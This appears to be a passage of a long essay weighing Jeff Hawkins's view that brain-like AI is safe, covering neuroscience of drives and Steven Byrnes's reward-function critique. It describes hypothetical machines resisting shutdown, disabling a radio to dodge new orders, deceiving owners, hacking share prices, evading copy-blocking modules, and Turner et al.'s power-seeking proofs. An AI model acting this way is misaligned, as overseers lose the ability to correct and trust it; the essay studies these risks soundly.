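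None of the harms on his list requires a machine to disobey orders. An autonomous weapon that follows every order is dangerous because of what it is ordered to do. Obedient machines can also cause accidents. Suppose a machine controlling the chlorine in a city's water supply gets the dose badly wrong. It stops as soon as the staff tell it to, but they don't notice the error for an hour, and by then thousands of people have drunk the water. The robots on Mars would have a similar problem, since a radio signal from Earth can take more than twenty minutes to reach them.

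A machine also doesn't need to command the world's resources to do serious harm. The waterworks machine controls only a few valves. Even a machine that resisted its owners could kill many people before they cut off its power. Hawkins's second improbability is close to a requirement for machines to defeat humanity, but it has little bearing on smaller disasters.

Nielsen (2025) goes further in *ASI existential risk*, arguing that even extinction could happen without a rogue machine. He thinks the basic danger is that superintelligent systems would give people power and make dangerous technologies easier to create. He also thinks many people mistakenly dismiss existential risk altogether because they find a rogue machine implausible.

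One of Hawkins's examples fits Nielsen's argument better than his own. In the tenth chapter of his book, he imagines an intelligent machine that works inside living cells and understands proteins as easily as people understand coffee cups. He pictures it being used in medicine, to remove bad proteins and repair damaged ones. In the next chapter he says that the surest way to kill everyone would be to design a highly infectious virus that the human immune system cannot fight. Designing such a virus would require a deep understanding of proteins, which the machine he describes would have. Even if the machine answered every question its owner asked, stopped whenever told to and had no wish to replicate, it could still help its owner make a virus that replicates.

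## Does the brain separate thinking from wanting?

Hawkins's argument about machines depends on the claim that an animal's neocortex holds knowledge and the rest of its brain supplies the wants. His imagined conversation about food and tigers illustrates this claim but does not test it. Physiologists have been testing the second half of the claim since the 1820s by removing an animal's cortex and watching what the animal still tries to do.

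### Animals without a cortex

A rat can lose nearly all of its cortex and still behave so normally that a casual observer would not pick it out in a cage. According to Merker (2007), who reviewed decades of experiments on animals without a cortex, such rats eat, groom, swim, climb, defend themselves and mate. Females that lost the cortex soon after birth can raise pups to maturity, although they make poorer mothers. Cats that lost the cortex as kittens find their way around by sight and touch, and can learn to tell visual patterns apart in a T-shaped maze.

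In *Effects of neonatal decortication on the social play of juvenile rats* (1994), Panksepp, Normansell and colleagues tested whether young rats without a cortex also keep the urge to play. They removed the cortex of newborn rats, later put these rats in pairs, and compared them with normal rats. They counted how often one rat pinned the other, timed the pins, and used a platform that registered movement to measure how vigorously the rats played. The rats without a cortex pinned each other about half as often and for less time, but they played just as vigorously, and their play looked essentially normal.

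*Affect before diagnosis* (White, 2026) describes a classroom exercise in which Panksepp had sixteen graduate students each watch a pair of rats for half an hour. One rat had had its cortex removed at three days old, and the other had undergone only a sham operation. When Panksepp asked which was which, twelve students got it wrong, compared with the eight or so expected from guessing. Those twelve thought the rat without a cortex seemed more interested in the world.

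So play, hunger and sex do not need a cortex, at least in rats. But some learning also survives in the same experiments, which complicates the idea that the neocortex does the thinking. *The autonomic nervous system and the brainstem* describes an experiment by Oakley in which normal rats and rats missing 98.8 percent of their neocortex learned to run a two-choice apparatus for food. The two groups completed the preliminary training in about the same number of trials.

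Rats do lose some abilities without a cortex. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*, a 2025 review, notes that these rats often feed, fight or groom at the wrong time or place. *What might decorticate rats tell us about the distribution of consciousness?*, which is somewhat wary of these old experiments, reports that such rats also stop hoarding food and cannot reason abstractly about locations. Damage to a single cortical area can disrupt an animal's reaction to pain, yet rats with no cortex quickly learn to avoid a source of shocks. Nobody has a settled explanation for this discrepancy.

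An older experiment, in which the French physiologist Pierre Flourens removed a hen's cerebral lobes in the 1820s and kept it alive for six months, had a different result. *Experimental Researches on the Properties and Functions of the Nervous System* reports that the hen did not peck or eat of its own accord, though a sudden disturbance could rouse it and set off well-coordinated movements. But a bird's cerebral lobes contain much of the basal ganglia as well as its counterpart of the cortex. The basal ganglia are a group of structures deep in the brain that help to select actions, and most of the experiments on rats spared them. The hen's hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain that regulates hunger and thirst, presumably still registered its need for food, but the hen may have lacked whatever turns a need into an attempt to meet it.

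Nobody can do the opposite operation, which would be closer to Hawkins's machine, and keep a neocortex working normally after removing everything else.

### Switching a drive on

Researchers can also look for the origin of a drive by stimulating small groups of cells. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) reviews rodent experiments in which stimulating particular groups in the hypothalamus, brainstem and nearby regions produced thirst, itch, nausea, a hunger for air, or something like the experience of social isolation. In a few human patients, stimulating the midbrain or hypothalamus has brought on despair, shame or extreme generosity.

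White adds that epileptic seizures starting in the hypothalamus can make people laugh or cry, and that some patients report feeling real mirth as they laugh. But the surgeon Wilder Penfield spent decades stimulating the exposed cortex of awake patients, which produced sensations, movements and fragments of memory but did not reliably produce emotion. White concludes that the cortex restrains emotion rather than generating it.

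That goes a bit too far, because stimulating a cell group may trigger a feeling that other regions help to produce. White also calls the play of rats without a cortex virtually indistinguishable from normal play in overall vigour, which is correct but omits that the number of pins was halved. *The rough-and-tumble play of rats as a natural behavior* reports that rats need the cortex, especially its prefrontal part, to adjust their play to what their partner does and who the partner is. Still, the evidence that thirst and nausea start below the cortex is strong, because experimenters could produce both by stimulating cells there.

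### The old brain is not older

Hawkins's labels are much harder to defend than his claim about drives. They resemble the "triune brain" of the neuroscientist Paul MacLean, who thought three brains had evolved, one on top of another: a reptilian one for instinct, an early mammalian one for emotion, and the neocortex for thought. The astronomer Carl Sagan helped make the idea famous, as the McGill Office for Science and Society recounts in *You Do Not Have a Lizard Brain*.

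In 2020 the psychologists Joseph Cesario and David Johnson and the biologist Heather Eisthen disputed this picture in a paper called "Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside". They argued that brains did not evolve by adding new layers to an old core, and that psychologists who believed otherwise had held back their field. Salon's *No, you don't have a "lizard brain"* (2020) brought the paper to a wider public. *Psychologists don't really believe that, do they?* (2020) reproduces one of the paper's examples, from the most widely used introductory psychology textbook, which describes sharks as having a simple brain that mainly regulates basic survival.

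The anatomy counts against MacLean's view that mammals added new structures to the brain. Reptiles have counterparts of these structures, and *Art therapy and neuroscience* explains that they differ between the two groups in size and proportion. The counterpart of the neocortex is part of the pallium, which birds and reptiles, including Hawkins's crocodile, also have. The supposedly old parts have also kept changing. *Comparative analysis of four nuclei in the human brainstem* reports clusters of cells in the human brainstem that other species do not appear to have, and notes that the cerebellum expanded alongside the cortex.

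Hawkins could answer that what matters to an engineer is whether a part can be removed, not how old it is. That is fair, but the layered story made the neocortex seem obviously removable, because evolution had apparently added it to an animal that already worked. If the pallium and the hypothalamus have instead evolved side by side for half a billion years, each has had plenty of time to become dependent on the other. Testing whether they did means studying how they work together today, and patients with brain damage provide some of the evidence.

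### Elliot and the four decks

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio had a patient, known as Elliot, who suffered a large injury to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (the lower middle part of the frontal lobes) after surgery for a tumour. According to Edge's *Caring Machines*, Elliot's memory, vocabulary, and mathematical and spatial reasoning were as good as before, but he could no longer run his life. He struggled to decide what to have for lunch, when to see a doctor, or which colour of pen to use to write the date in his calendar. Damasio thought that Elliot had lost the emotions that normally mark one option as better than another.

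In 1994, Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues at the University of Iowa published a card game they had devised to study such patients in the laboratory. It became known as the Iowa gambling task. The player gets a $2,000 loan in play money and draws 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks, without knowing when the game will end. Every card pays something, and some also carry a penalty.

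- Decks A and B pay $100 a card, but the penalties in every ten cards add up to $1,250. Ten cards therefore lose the player 1,250 − 1,000 = $250.
- Decks C and D pay only $50 a card, with penalties of $250 in every ten. Ten cards therefore earn the player 500 − 250 = $250.

Healthy players tried all the decks and gradually settled on C and D, while patients with damage like Elliot's kept going back to A and B. In a second study, from 1997, the researchers measured how much ten healthy players and six patients sweated before each choice. The healthy players, unlike the patients, began to sweat before reaching for a bad deck, and this started before they could say what was wrong with it. Three of the patients eventually worked out which decks were bad but still chose badly. Damasio took this as evidence that bodily signals guide good decisions before conscious knowledge does.

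Later researchers have undermined much of that interpretation. Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) questioned healthy players in more detail during the game and found that those who chose well could usually say which decks were better. So the players may simply have acted on what they knew.

Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) noticed that in the original order the first cards make the bad decks, A and B, look good, because the big penalties come later. Players first learn to prefer those decks and then have to unlearn that preference. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, patients with ventromedial damage did about as well as healthy people. Their difficulty in the original game may therefore have been in giving up a preference once it led to losses, which is a narrower problem than not caring about the future.

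These criticisms weaken the card game as a demonstration that emotion guides choice, but they don't explain Elliot's trouble deciding on lunch. His case fits part of Hawkins's view quite well, since he kept his knowledge of the world and lost the ability to use it in choosing. However, the tumour and surgery had damaged his cortex, and on a strict version of Hawkins's division, that damage should have reduced his knowledge and left his values intact. The human neocortex evidently helps compare how good things are, even if it gets its first standards of good and bad from elsewhere.

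*Caring Machines* concludes, in line with Hawkins's argument, that people have nothing to fear from thinking machines unless those machines can also feel, because a machine without feelings would never make a decision. But Elliot's case is evidence only about how a human brain ranks its options. Russell's coffee robot ranked its options without feelings, by comparing 0.9 with 0.99.

### How the brain picks an action

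The neocortex does not select actions alone. Most of it sends signals to the striatum, the main entrance to the basal ganglia, and the signals return to the cortex by way of the thalamus, a relay station in the middle of the brain. In the standard account, the loop works roughly like this:

1. Activity in the cortex represents several things the animal could do next.
2. The output cells of the basal ganglia are normally active all the time, and they hold the thalamus back.
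3. If one option excites the striatum strongly enough, the striatum silences some of these output cells.
4. The corresponding part of the thalamus is then free to excite the cortex, which strengthens that option, while a second route through the basal ganglia helps to suppress its rivals.

Dopamine adjusts how easily an option gets through. Midbrain cells release more dopamine when an outcome is better than the animal expected and less when it is worse. Suppose a rat rates turning right at 0.2 and then finds cheese worth 1. The surprise is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the resulting burst of dopamine strengthens the connections in the striatum that led to the turn. Once the rat rates the turn at 1, the cheese produces no surprise and the connections stop changing. Dopamine thus acts as a reward signal, which gives a learning system a measure of how good an outcome or plan is.

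Dopamine also affects whether an animal acts at all. People with Parkinson's disease, in which dopamine cells die, have trouble starting movements they know how to make. In 2005 Siobhan Robinson and colleagues found a clearer separation between knowing and acting in mice that had been unable to make dopamine since birth. Such mice hardly move and will starve without treatment. The researchers gave some of them caffeine, which made them active enough to run through a T-shaped maze with food in one arm. These mice did not seek out the food as normal mice do, but when the researchers later restored their dopamine, they showed that they had learned where the food was.

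This is probably the best evidence for Hawkins's separation of knowing from wanting. The mice had learned a small piece of a world model with no dopamine to reward them for it, but while they lacked dopamine, that knowledge was almost useless to them.

Other loops of the same kind run through the prefrontal cortex, which handles planning and holds things in mind. Many neuroscientists therefore suspect that the basal ganglia select thoughts much as they select movements, letting one idea into the foreground and keeping others out. The evidence is less direct than for movement, because experimenters can observe a rat's movements but not its thoughts. If they are right, value affects thinking itself, long before anyone acts. *A global framework for a systemic view of brain modeling* also describes many two-way control loops between older and more recent brain structures, for emotion and motivation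 as well as movement.

### Byrnes's repair

Steven Byrnes has tried to keep the useful part of Hawkins's division. He sorts brain structures by whether they learn from scratch, meaning that their output is useless to the newborn animal and becomes useful only through experience. He estimates that more than 90 percent of the human brain learns this way, including the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum, most of the basal ganglia and the amygdala, which Hawkins counts as old brain. Byrnes calls these structures the learning subsystem. The hypothalamus and brainstem make up most of the rest, which he calls the steering subsystem. It holds instincts that evolution built into the genome, and it sends the learning subsystem signals that mark things as good or bad.

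Byrnes uses a mouse to explain why an animal needs both. A dark shape growing larger overhead is often a bird of prey, and a mouse that had to learn this by trial and error would not live long. Its genome therefore has to connect a detector for such shapes to the circuit for running away. The detector can't be in the visual cortex, because it isn't fixed in advance which cells there will represent birds, or whether any will. So the mouse has a second, cruder visual system in the brainstem, where the wiring is fixed.

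Neither subsystem is newer than the other. Byrnes thinks the earliest vertebrates had simple versions of both, and that even fruit flies have a structure that learns in a similar way. The learning part then grew enormously in mammals, especially humans. By his figures, the telencephalon, which contains the striatum and the cortex or its counterpart, makes up 22 percent of a frog's brain, 45 percent of a crocodile's and 87 percent of a human's. It also makes up 77 percent of the brain in certain parrots, which are clever despite having no neocortex in the mammalian sense.

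Chen and Macosko reach the same division from different evidence, and explicitly contrast it with Hawkins's old and new brain. Recent atlases of the mouse brain classify millions of cells by which genes they use. The cortex, striatum and cerebellum contain huge numbers of neurons but relatively few types, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain far fewer neurons but many more types. Chen and Macosko argue that a general learning procedure can grow by adding copies of the same parts, much as engineers enlarge a neural network. Instincts are more like a tax code, in which every rule needs its own provision. Swallowing alone uses dozens of muscles in a precise sequence, coordinated with breathing so that food does not enter the airway.

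This pattern is what one would expect if Hawkins is right that the cortex repeats one procedure and gets its drives from elsewhere, although a count of cell types alone cannot show what the cells do. The pattern supports his engineering idea better than his own labels do.

The repaired division also removes the contrast Hawkins likes to draw between a noble neocortex and a base old brain. Chen and Macosko place compassion, social bonding and curiosity in the steering subsystem along with hunger. They do not think steering is permanently fixed, since puberty, body fat and social dominance can change which drives are strongest.

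### Do drives originate outside the neocortex?

The brain almost certainly separates thinking from hunger, thirst, pain and the sex drive. Removing the cortex leaves these drives in place, and stimulating certain cells below it can trigger several of them. A machine that copied only the neocortex would therefore have no reason to feel thirsty.

The case that the brain separates thinking from wanting is weaker for subtler wants. Byrnes suggests that human brainstems reward high social status and squirrel brainstems reward burying nuts, so similar learning procedures produce very different animals. But a brainstem has no concept of status, and in 2021 he admitted that nobody knew how it could tell whether a person was popular. He has since proposed mechanisms, but compassion and the wish to be admired remain much harder to trace than thirst.

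Many of the things people want also combine both parts. Someone who wants to get out of debt needs the concept of debt, which only the learning subsystem has, and a reason to find debt unpleasant, which Byrnes traces to the steering subsystem. So a goal can be new and depend on the neocortex for its content, even though the drives behind it are ancient. Elliot's injury also suggests that the neocortex stores or compares such learned values. A faithful copy of the neocortex would lack hunger, but it would probably have the machinery to learn to want whatever a reward signal marked as good.

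### Could a neocortex think usefully with no signal of value?

A neocortex without drives could still learn, since learning by prediction needs no goal. Byrnes distinguishes this kind of learning from a motive to reduce errors, which would affect what an animal decides to do and would need a reward. Such a neocortex could in principle build a world model from a stream of recordings and answer simple questions from it. The answers would come to mind the way a name does when we see a familiar face.

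Harder thinking requires a thinker to choose what to think about next, and Byrnes points out that accurate prediction doesn't help with this choice. The prediction "I will move my arm" comes true if the arm works, and "I will now break this problem into smaller ones" comes true in the same way. Predictive success can't distinguish a good plan from a pointless one if both come true as soon as the thinker adopts them. A mathematician could fill a notebook with correct sums without getting closer to a proof. Something has to favour productive lines of thought, and Byrnes believes that in people, reward does this for every thought.

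He holds this view cautiously and allows that people may yet find a way to do without rewards. Researchers have tried since 2012 to design capable machines without them. But the loops through the basal ganglia make his view plausible for brains, and Hawkins himself told Fridman that a neocortex without motivation could be called useless. Hawkins therefore has good support for his claim that a neocortex could know a great deal and want nothing, but much less for the idea that it could do a scientist's work without wanting anything.

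The signal the machine needs could be something quite unlike fear or ambition, such as a score that rises whenever a proof-checking program accepts another step. Byrnes expects that a machine learning from scratch will also need some form of curiosity at the start, and probably something to direct it, since otherwise the machine might spend forever finding patterns in the shapes of clouds. He thinks its builders could turn the curiosity off once the machine knows enough about the world. A machine trying to invent a better solar cell would still seek information, because by then it would have learned that information helps.

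## 2021: Steven Byrnes's reply, that giving the machine a job brings the problem back

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training, says Hawkins first got him interested in the idea that neuroscience might lead to machines as capable as people. That interest became an all-consuming hobby and then a job. When he reviewed *A Thousand Brains* in 2021, he accepted nearly all of its framework for thinking about the brain. But he thought a machine built on that framework might kill everyone by accident unless researchers first solved a problem that Hawkins hardly discussed. He compared solving it to Enrico Fermi's invention of control rods before building the first nuclear reactor.

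Byrnes agrees with Hawkins that intelligence does not produce goals by itself. In *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2026), he gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program that learns from a reward signal. If a programmer fixes the signal at zero, MuZero will produce random outputs for ever. It won't start fighting for justice or, presumably, for its own survival. The two men disagree about what happens once somebody gives the machine a job.

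### What goes in the Judge

Hawkins did not want his construction robots to reach Mars and lie in the sun all day, so something in them has to favour building over sunbathing. Byrnes turned Hawkins's imagined conversation about food and tigers into a diagram with two boxes. One is the artificial neocortex, which proposes plans. The other, which Byrnes calls the Judge, rates each plan as good or bad, and the neocortex pursues those rated good. Byrnes then asked what code an engineer should write for the Judge.

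Byrnes assumed that the Judge would be a fairly simple program that people write by hand, even though an engineer would like one that understands what a habitat is for. He assumed this because a Judge that understood Mars, habitats and people would itself be an intelligent machine, and would need a Judge of its own to make it care whether the robots built anything.

He was open to other designs, including a neural network with no goals of its own that engineers train to recognise good plans, but he didn't know what to train it on. He raised a stronger objection in *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)* (2026). When researchers search for the image that a trained classifier rates highest, they get bizarre patterns instead of a good picture of the object. A machine that searches for the plan its Judge rates highest is likely to find the Judge's mistakes in the same way. This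 is a serious problem for a machine that considers a huge range of unusual plans, but much less so for one that chooses among a few ordinary ones.

### The missing lubricant

A simple Judge also has to guide complicated work. Suppose the colony needs an oxygen machine, the oxygen machine needs a gear, and the gear needs a lubricant, which nobody packed. The neocortex has to think of ways to get some, and the Judge has to favour the promising ideas, although its code contains nothing about lubricants. Byrnes's answer is that the Judge learns ratings by working backwards:

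1. It starts with a rule that rates the finished colony as good. (Byrnes doesn't know how to write this rule.)
2. The neocortex imagines a plan in which an oxygen machine helps to bring about the colony. The Judge records the pattern of activity that stands for "oxygen machine" as probably good.
3. The neocortex imagines a gear that makes the oxygen machine work, and the Judge records the pattern for "gear" as well.
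4. The pattern for "lubricant" gets a good rating in the same way, and so does any idea likely to produce some.

If the colony is worth 1 and each step back keeps nine-tenths of the value (both numbers are invented), the oxygen machine is worth 0.9, the gear 0.81 and the lubricant about 0.73. The Judge ends up with a long table of patterns and ratings, but no information about what the patterns mean. Byrnes at first thought that the basal ganglia store a table like this in the human brain, and later decided that other structures are also involved.

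A robot needs such a table to be useful, because its builders cannot list every gear and lubricant in advance. But the same process gives a good rating to anything else that helps to complete the colony, including a working radio, a full battery and not being switched off. So the robots have the same kind of reason to resist interference as Russell's coffee robot, an example Byrnes borrows. If they expect mission control to order them to survey a crater instead, the Judge will still use the old rule, and will give a higher rating to a plan that turns off the radio receiver before the order arrives. The robots' intelligence doesn't prevent this, because the Judge rates the plans even if the neocortex understands what mission control wants.

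### A bad rule, or bad ratings from a good rule

Byrnes describes two ways for a machine of this kind to end up with a harmful goal. He calls them outer and inner misalignment.

In outer misalignment, the rule in the Judge is a poor stand-in for what people want. Byrnes imagines making a machine the chief executive of an American company. The shareholders sue, and he reluctantly gives the Judge the only rule their lawyers will accept, which is that a higher share price is good and a lower one is bad. For a year or two the machine makes good business decisions while working out how to break into the stock exchange's computers and set its share price to infinity. To stop anyone from undoing this, it copies itself around the internet and hires freelancers for small, odd jobs that, without their knowledge, help create a pandemic virus.

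A machine would need to be far more capable to create the virus than to make good business decisions. But the underlying fault can appear in very simple programs. The 2026 FAQ retells a case that Lehman and colleagues reported in 2018. A graduate student used simulated evolution to produce a program that played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. The student wanted good play, but the scoring rule counted only wins, and the winning program won by default by requesting moves so far away that its opponent crashed.

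Byrnes expected people to answer that maximising a share price is obviously a foolish goal, and he asked what they would write instead. On Numenta's own forum, in the discussion *My "Thousand Brains" book review*, one participant suggested giving the chief executive several measures of success, as animals have, and counting lawsuits against the company as a penalty. Several measures are harder to cheat than one, but a machine that loses points for lawsuits has a reason to keep injured customers from finding out who injured them. Byrnes has since said that a machine that wanted a mixture of paperclips, staples and other office supplies would be no safer than one that wanted only paperclips, and that a mixture helps only if it includes real concern for people.

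*We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) shows how hard it is to write such concern into code. The code can only respond to lies that somebody detects, so a penalty for lying, which sounds like a good idea, is in practice a penalty for getting caught lying, which sounds like a bad one.

Inner misalignment can occur even if the rule is a good one. It happens when the ratings the Judge has recorded differ from the ratings its rule would give the actual results. This could produce the sunbathing robots. A robot with a flat battery builds nothing, so the Judge records charging as good. If that rating stays high once the battery is full, the robot will lie in the sun all day.

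More experience would probably correct that mistake. Other mistakes may be too brief to notice, or may become permanent. Suppose the rule includes a large penalty for harming astronauts, but no astronauts have arrived yet, so the penalty has never affected the recorded ratings. Byrnes points out in the FAQ that a machine able to rewrite its own rule might delete a part like this before it mattered.

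Byrnes cited Hawkins himself as evidence that learned values can turn against the system that trained them. *A Thousand Brains* has a subsection on how the neocortex can thwart the old brain, and Hawkins thinks it should. Byrnes found it remarkable that Hawkins could plan this so gleefully without seeing what might go wrong when engineers give a machine a similar motivation system.

*Reward Function Design* (2025) gives a clearer example of the same thing. Taking a highly addictive drug would produce a large reward in the brain, yet many people avoid it because they don't want to become addicted. Some people with an addiction take a medicine that makes alcohol unpleasant or blocks the effect of opioids, which comes close to editing their own reward signal. Most people would approve of this, but an engineer who had written a reward signal to control a machine would have reason to worry if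 the machine did the same.

The comparison damages Hawkins's argument a little less than it seems to. Byrnes thinks that a person can like the thought of eating sweets and dislike the thought of being someone who eats sweets, and he traces the dislike to social instincts in the brainstem. On that account, what Hawkins calls the old brain is responsible for both sides of the conflict, and the neocortex has no goals of its own, as Hawkins always said. The example shows that nobody can predict what a learning machine will do by looking at its built-in drives one at a time. It doesn't show that the result will usually be harmful, and Byrnes didn't claim that.

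### A simple block on copying

Hawkins expected engineers to build in safety features like the automatic brakes on his car. Byrnes supported this, and tried to work out what code would keep a machine from copying itself. A module that understood the world well enough to recognise every form of copying would need its own motivation, so he again assumed a simple module, which might detect when something is copying the machine's source code and stop the operation.

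A block like this works well against accidents. Suppose there are a hundred ways to make a copy and the block catches ninety-nine of them. It will almost certainly stop a machine that starts copying itself because of a random fault. But a machine with a reason to copy itself can study the block, look for the hundredth way, or disable the block, and it is much more intelligent than the blocking module.

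Byrnes still wanted engineers to include the block. He thought it would be most useful in the machine's "early childhood", when it is not yet very capable and might do something dangerous while trying things out. He wanted the machine to later have motivations that make it approve of the block and even repair it if it broke. But engineers would have to install the right motivation, which is the problem they started with.

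The alternative is a barrier that no machine could break. Byrnes cited a proposal by Marcus Hutter and colleagues that uses several stages of airtight boxes, metal cages that stop radio signals, and laser interlocks. He thought it belonged in a film about a diamond heist, but allowed that it might work. Such a barrier suits a machine that answers questions, but not a robot that has to build things on Mars.

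His argument is strongest for software on ordinary networked computers. Mars would be a fairly good barrier, since it has few spare computers and only a slow radio link to Earth. These limits don't depend on a module recognising what the machine is doing. They would not contain the machine that runs a company, though, and companies will probably want more machines of that kind.

### What Hawkins could answer

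A defender of Hawkins could accept everything Byrnes says about the Judge and argue that sensible owners would never give a machine an open-ended job like "build a colony". They would give it narrow tasks, ensure that new instructions could override its goals, and divide control over it among several people.

On Mars, a narrow task might be to level one patch of ground by Friday, after which people decide what comes next. Byrnes's later work supports this. He wrote in 2026 that a machine's reasons to gain resources or avoid shutdown are not inevitable. They come from preferences about the future, especially weeks or months away, because these steps take time to bring any benefit. A robot with no interest in anything after Friday gains very little by copying itself. The builders would need a rule that really does end the robot's interest on Friday, and a result they can inspect. They would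 also need the patience to do the long-range planning they had hoped to leave to the machine.

Byrnes doubts that they would be patient. He expects a less careful company to build a machine with long-term goals and outcompete them. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he adds that if somebody found a safe way to use such a machine to cure cancer, the world would still be exposed to the next company's machine. This is a good argument against complacency, but it concerns competition between companies, so Hawkins's own robots could still be safe.

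The robot would have no reason to turn off its radio if its goal yielded to new instructions. A participant on the Numenta forum argued that the robot should not value coffee, only pleasing its owner. Byrnes agreed that "do whatever my owner wants" lacks the obvious faults of a goal like fetching coffee, and said that knowing how to install such a goal would be a giant leap forward.

He explained the difficulty with a remote control that has a "good" button and a "bad" button. After training, the robot might have learned to value any of these:

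- the owner approving of what it did and pressing "good", in which case it may deceive him when it won't get caught;
- the owner pressing "good" for whatever reason, in which case it may force him to;
- the button going down, in which case it may kill him and press it itself.

All three robots behave well as long as good behaviour is the easiest way to earn the reward, so the owner can't tell them apart by watching. Byrnes thought the button was promising only if researchers learned to look inside the machine and reward it for doing the right thing for the right reason.

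He has also sketched a machine that gives each plan two scores, one for how well it achieves the task and one for how well it fits the idea that "the humans will remain in control". To use invented numbers, suppose an honest plan that keeps the radio on scores 0.8 for building the colony and 1 for human control, while a plan that turns the radio off scores 0.95 and 0. If the machine averages the scores, the honest plan wins by 0.9 to 0.475. But suppose a third plan keeps the radio on and sends mission control misleading reports. If it scores 0.95 for the colony, and the machine's idea of "control" is loose enough to give it 0.9 for that, its average of 0.925 beats the honest plan. So the proposal needs a machine whose idea of human control is about as strict as people's and stays that way as it learns.

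Hawkins suggested divided control when he mentioned the rule that several people must act together to launch a missile. One group could control the robots' power, another their communications and a third any changes to their software. Each group would need its own way of finding out what the robots are doing, because if all three relied on the robots' reports, one convincing false report would deceive them all.

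One forum participant made a similar suggestion, which was to set machines against each other. The FBI and the Defense Department would have intelligent machines too, he argued, and those would treat the rogue chief executive as a threat. Byrnes asked him to imagine that the FBI had hired him as a programmer. Nine-tenths of its new supercomputer runs the artificial neocortex, and the rest is reserved for the Judge. Byrnes asked what he should write there so that the machine follows properly issued orders in letter and spirit. The participant proposed maximising the number of rogue machines caught, but conceded that this had the same sort of problem as using the share price. For example, such a machine might do better if there were more rogue machines to catch.

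Owners who used all three precautions would be much safer than the man with the share price, at least while their machines were not much better than people at planning and persuasion. But leaving out the old brain does not provide any of these precautions. Somebody has to design them, test them, and keep paying for them even when a competitor does not.

### Has anyone worked out what to write?

In 2021 Byrnes thought he might be the only person actively working on what to put in the Judge of a neocortex-like machine. He later stopped using the name "Judge" and wrote instead about the reward function, the part of a program that computes the reward signal. In 2025 he complained that a typical 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning, which trains machines by reward, has a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be, and the rest is about how to maximise it. In the same post he called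 Hawkins's analysis of the old brain cursory and flawed, but gave him credit for having a proposal at all, since most researchers in the area had none.

By the end of 2025 he had two rough plans, which he described in *My AGI safety research* (2025). Engineers could try to give the machine a particular desire directly, such as a desire to invent a better solar cell. Or they could work out how human social instincts produce kindness and put something similar into the reward function. He thought both plans had "severe issues, which might or might not be solvable at all". He worried that the desire might not last as the machine kept learning, and that human instincts might produce decent behaviour only in someone who lives among people of roughly equal power.

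His understanding of the problem did change in those years. In most published research, rewards depend on what a machine visibly does or on the state of the world, and Byrnes expects such rewards to teach a capable machine to hide its misbehaviour. He believes human brains also reward thoughts. Someone who realises an hour later that a puzzling remark was a compliment feels pleased at that moment, though nothing outside has changed. To copy this, engineers would need a Judge that can interpret some of what the neocortex is doing, unlike the Judge he described in 2021, which only memorised patterns.

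In the July 2026 notes he tried to work out what a machine with such rewards would do. If it took pleasure only in believing that people were happy, a very powerful machine might strap everybody to tables on heroin drips. People also like to think that those they admire would approve of them, and this can grow into pride in being honest. Byrnes hopes to use that pride to build a machine that cares about finding the truth and telling people about it, even when they would rather not hear it. He says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but it is his favourite because the others seem even worse.

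Byrnes thinks he understands the problem better than he did in 2021, but he does not think anyone has solved it. For 2026, he aimed to make progress towards either pseudocode for a reward function (an outline detailed enough to program from) or a proof that no solution exists. In July he wrote, "I have no great plan for controlling AGI motivations at all." But in his FAQ from the same month, he wrote that a solution probably exists. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he considered the problem much harder than most language model researchers do, but somewhat less hard than Yudkowsky does.

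Nobody has built the kind of machine Byrnes is writing about, so he cannot test his reward functions on one. He thinks today's language models choose what to do mainly by imitating people, not by searching for whatever earns the most reward, so he doesn't take the fairly sensible way they follow instructions as evidence that a brain-like machine would do the same. By the same reasoning, his argument about the Judge gives little reason to expect bad behaviour from language models, unless their abilities come to depend overwhelmingly on training by reward.

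## 2021 to 2026: mathematical results on power-seeking and their critics

In the 2019 debate, Russell showed that a coffee robot could have a reason to disable its off switch, and LeCun and Zador doubted that the machines people build would be much like it. Nobody in that debate worked out how many goals would give a machine such a reason. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) cited both sides and tried to settle part of the dispute with a proof.

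### Four places to end up

The proof uses Markov decision processes, the kind of model Russell had used to describe his robot. In such a model, what happens next depends only on the system's present state and its action. A reward attached to each state represents the goal. Turner and colleagues left the rewards unspecified and asked which course of action would usually be best across the possible rewards.

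Suppose a system can either shut down, which leaves it permanently in one end state, or continue and choose among three others. Its goal depends only on where it ends up, and each of the four end states is equally likely to be the one its goal ranks highest. Shutting down is then best in one case out of four, and continuing is best in the other three. In those three cases, the system avoids shutdown because it couldn't reach its highest-ranked state afterwards, even though none of the goals places any value on survival itself. If continuing led to 999 end states, shutting down would be best in only one case out of a thousand.

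The theorem holds even if the goals are not equally likely. Four rewards, such as 10, 4, 1 and 0, can be distributed over the four end states in 24 ways, of which 6 put the 10 on shutdown and 18 put it elsewhere. Turner and colleagues proved that, for any set of rewards, the arrangements that make shutting down the best choice never outnumber those that make continuing the best choice. They applied this to the video game Pac-Man, in which a ghost that catches the player ends the game. Staying alive keeps thousands of other outcomes within reach, so avoiding the ghost is best for most ways of rewarding the game's states, including many unrelated to the usual score.

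They defined power as how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over a range of goals. If each end state gets a random reward between 0 and 1, shutdown is worth 0.5 on average, while the best of three states is worth 0.75. So the corridor gives the system more power than shutdown does.

Turner and colleagues found a counterexample showing that seeking power in this sense is not always the best plan. It is like a choice between two roads, one leading to a hub from which a driver can reach three towns, and the other going directly to only two of those towns. The hub gives more power, 0.75 compared with 0.67, but two in three drivers do better on the direct road.

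The three-in-four result also depends on the system giving weight to the distant future. If it gives weight only to the next moment, it compares being shut down with being in the corridor, and each is equally likely to score higher. This supports the defence of Hawkins in which owners give their machines short tasks with a deadline.

### From the proof to a trained machine

In their proof, Turner and colleagues assumed a system that can see the whole state of its world and always takes the best action. They acknowledged that trained systems rarely do, and that they had not proved that superintelligent machines will seek power.

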